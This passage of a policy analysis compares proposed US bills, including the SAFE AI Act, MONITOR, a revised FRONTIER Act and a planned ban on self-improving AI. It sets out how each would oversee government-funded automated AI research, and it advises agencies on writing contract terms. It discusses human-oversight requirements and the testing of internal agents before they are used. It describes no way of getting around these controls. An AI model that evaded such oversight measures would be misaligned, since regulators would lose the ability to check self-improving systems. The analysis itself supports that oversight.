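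This would give the Pentagon better information about large contractors, but it wouldn't require decision gates or tests of each version. At $48 million, the example award wouldn't reach the threshold on its own. The company would also have to file two sets of reports with different deadlines, so the agency should accept one report for both wherever it can.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that would apply regardless of who pays for the research: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

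| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it would do about automated AI research | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks–Gillibrand | Proposed in the Senate | Require reports from large Pentagon contractors | Rules within 180 days of passage |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Let the government limit the pace of progress and require human oversight | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other duties after 18 months |
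| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Require approval before a model's release, with outside verification | Once the regulator is running |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New version from Lori Trahan | Rely on outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Once the regulator is running |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four that directly addresses self-improvement. It would let the government's AI center require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they could examine agents that are never released. The sponsors also promise civil penalties, according to the Office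 of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

MONITOR would probably affect this research less. A company could run agents internally through many versions before it needed approval to release one, unless the regulator used its power to block them earlier.

FRONTIER might not cover the example company. The July version applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Only "large" developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, had to undergo an annual independent audit. Even at $10 million a month of public and private money, the example project would account for only $360 million of spending over the same period. The revised bill may use different thresholds.

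Two other proposals address self-improving AI by name. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the government's AI center to track how AI systems develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would produce information that a funding agency could use, without restricting the research. In *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the government has safeguards in place. Depending on its definitions, the bill could make the example award illegal.

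None of these proposals is likely to help an agency that signs an award soon. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass will expire in early January 2027. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by March 1, which would be very fast, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. A two-year award that started in January 2027 would then have four months left. Around the beginning of 2028, about eight months before those duties would apply, DARPA plans to start funding agents that rewrite their own code.

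A law can also go unenforced, as the 2025 export rule on model weights did. Commerce would enforce the SAFE AI Act, which would at least separate enforcement from the department that wanted the research, unless Commerce was funding that research. An agency that signs an award before the Act takes effect should state in the contract that its oversight terms continue under any new law, and that the stricter rule applies where the two differ.
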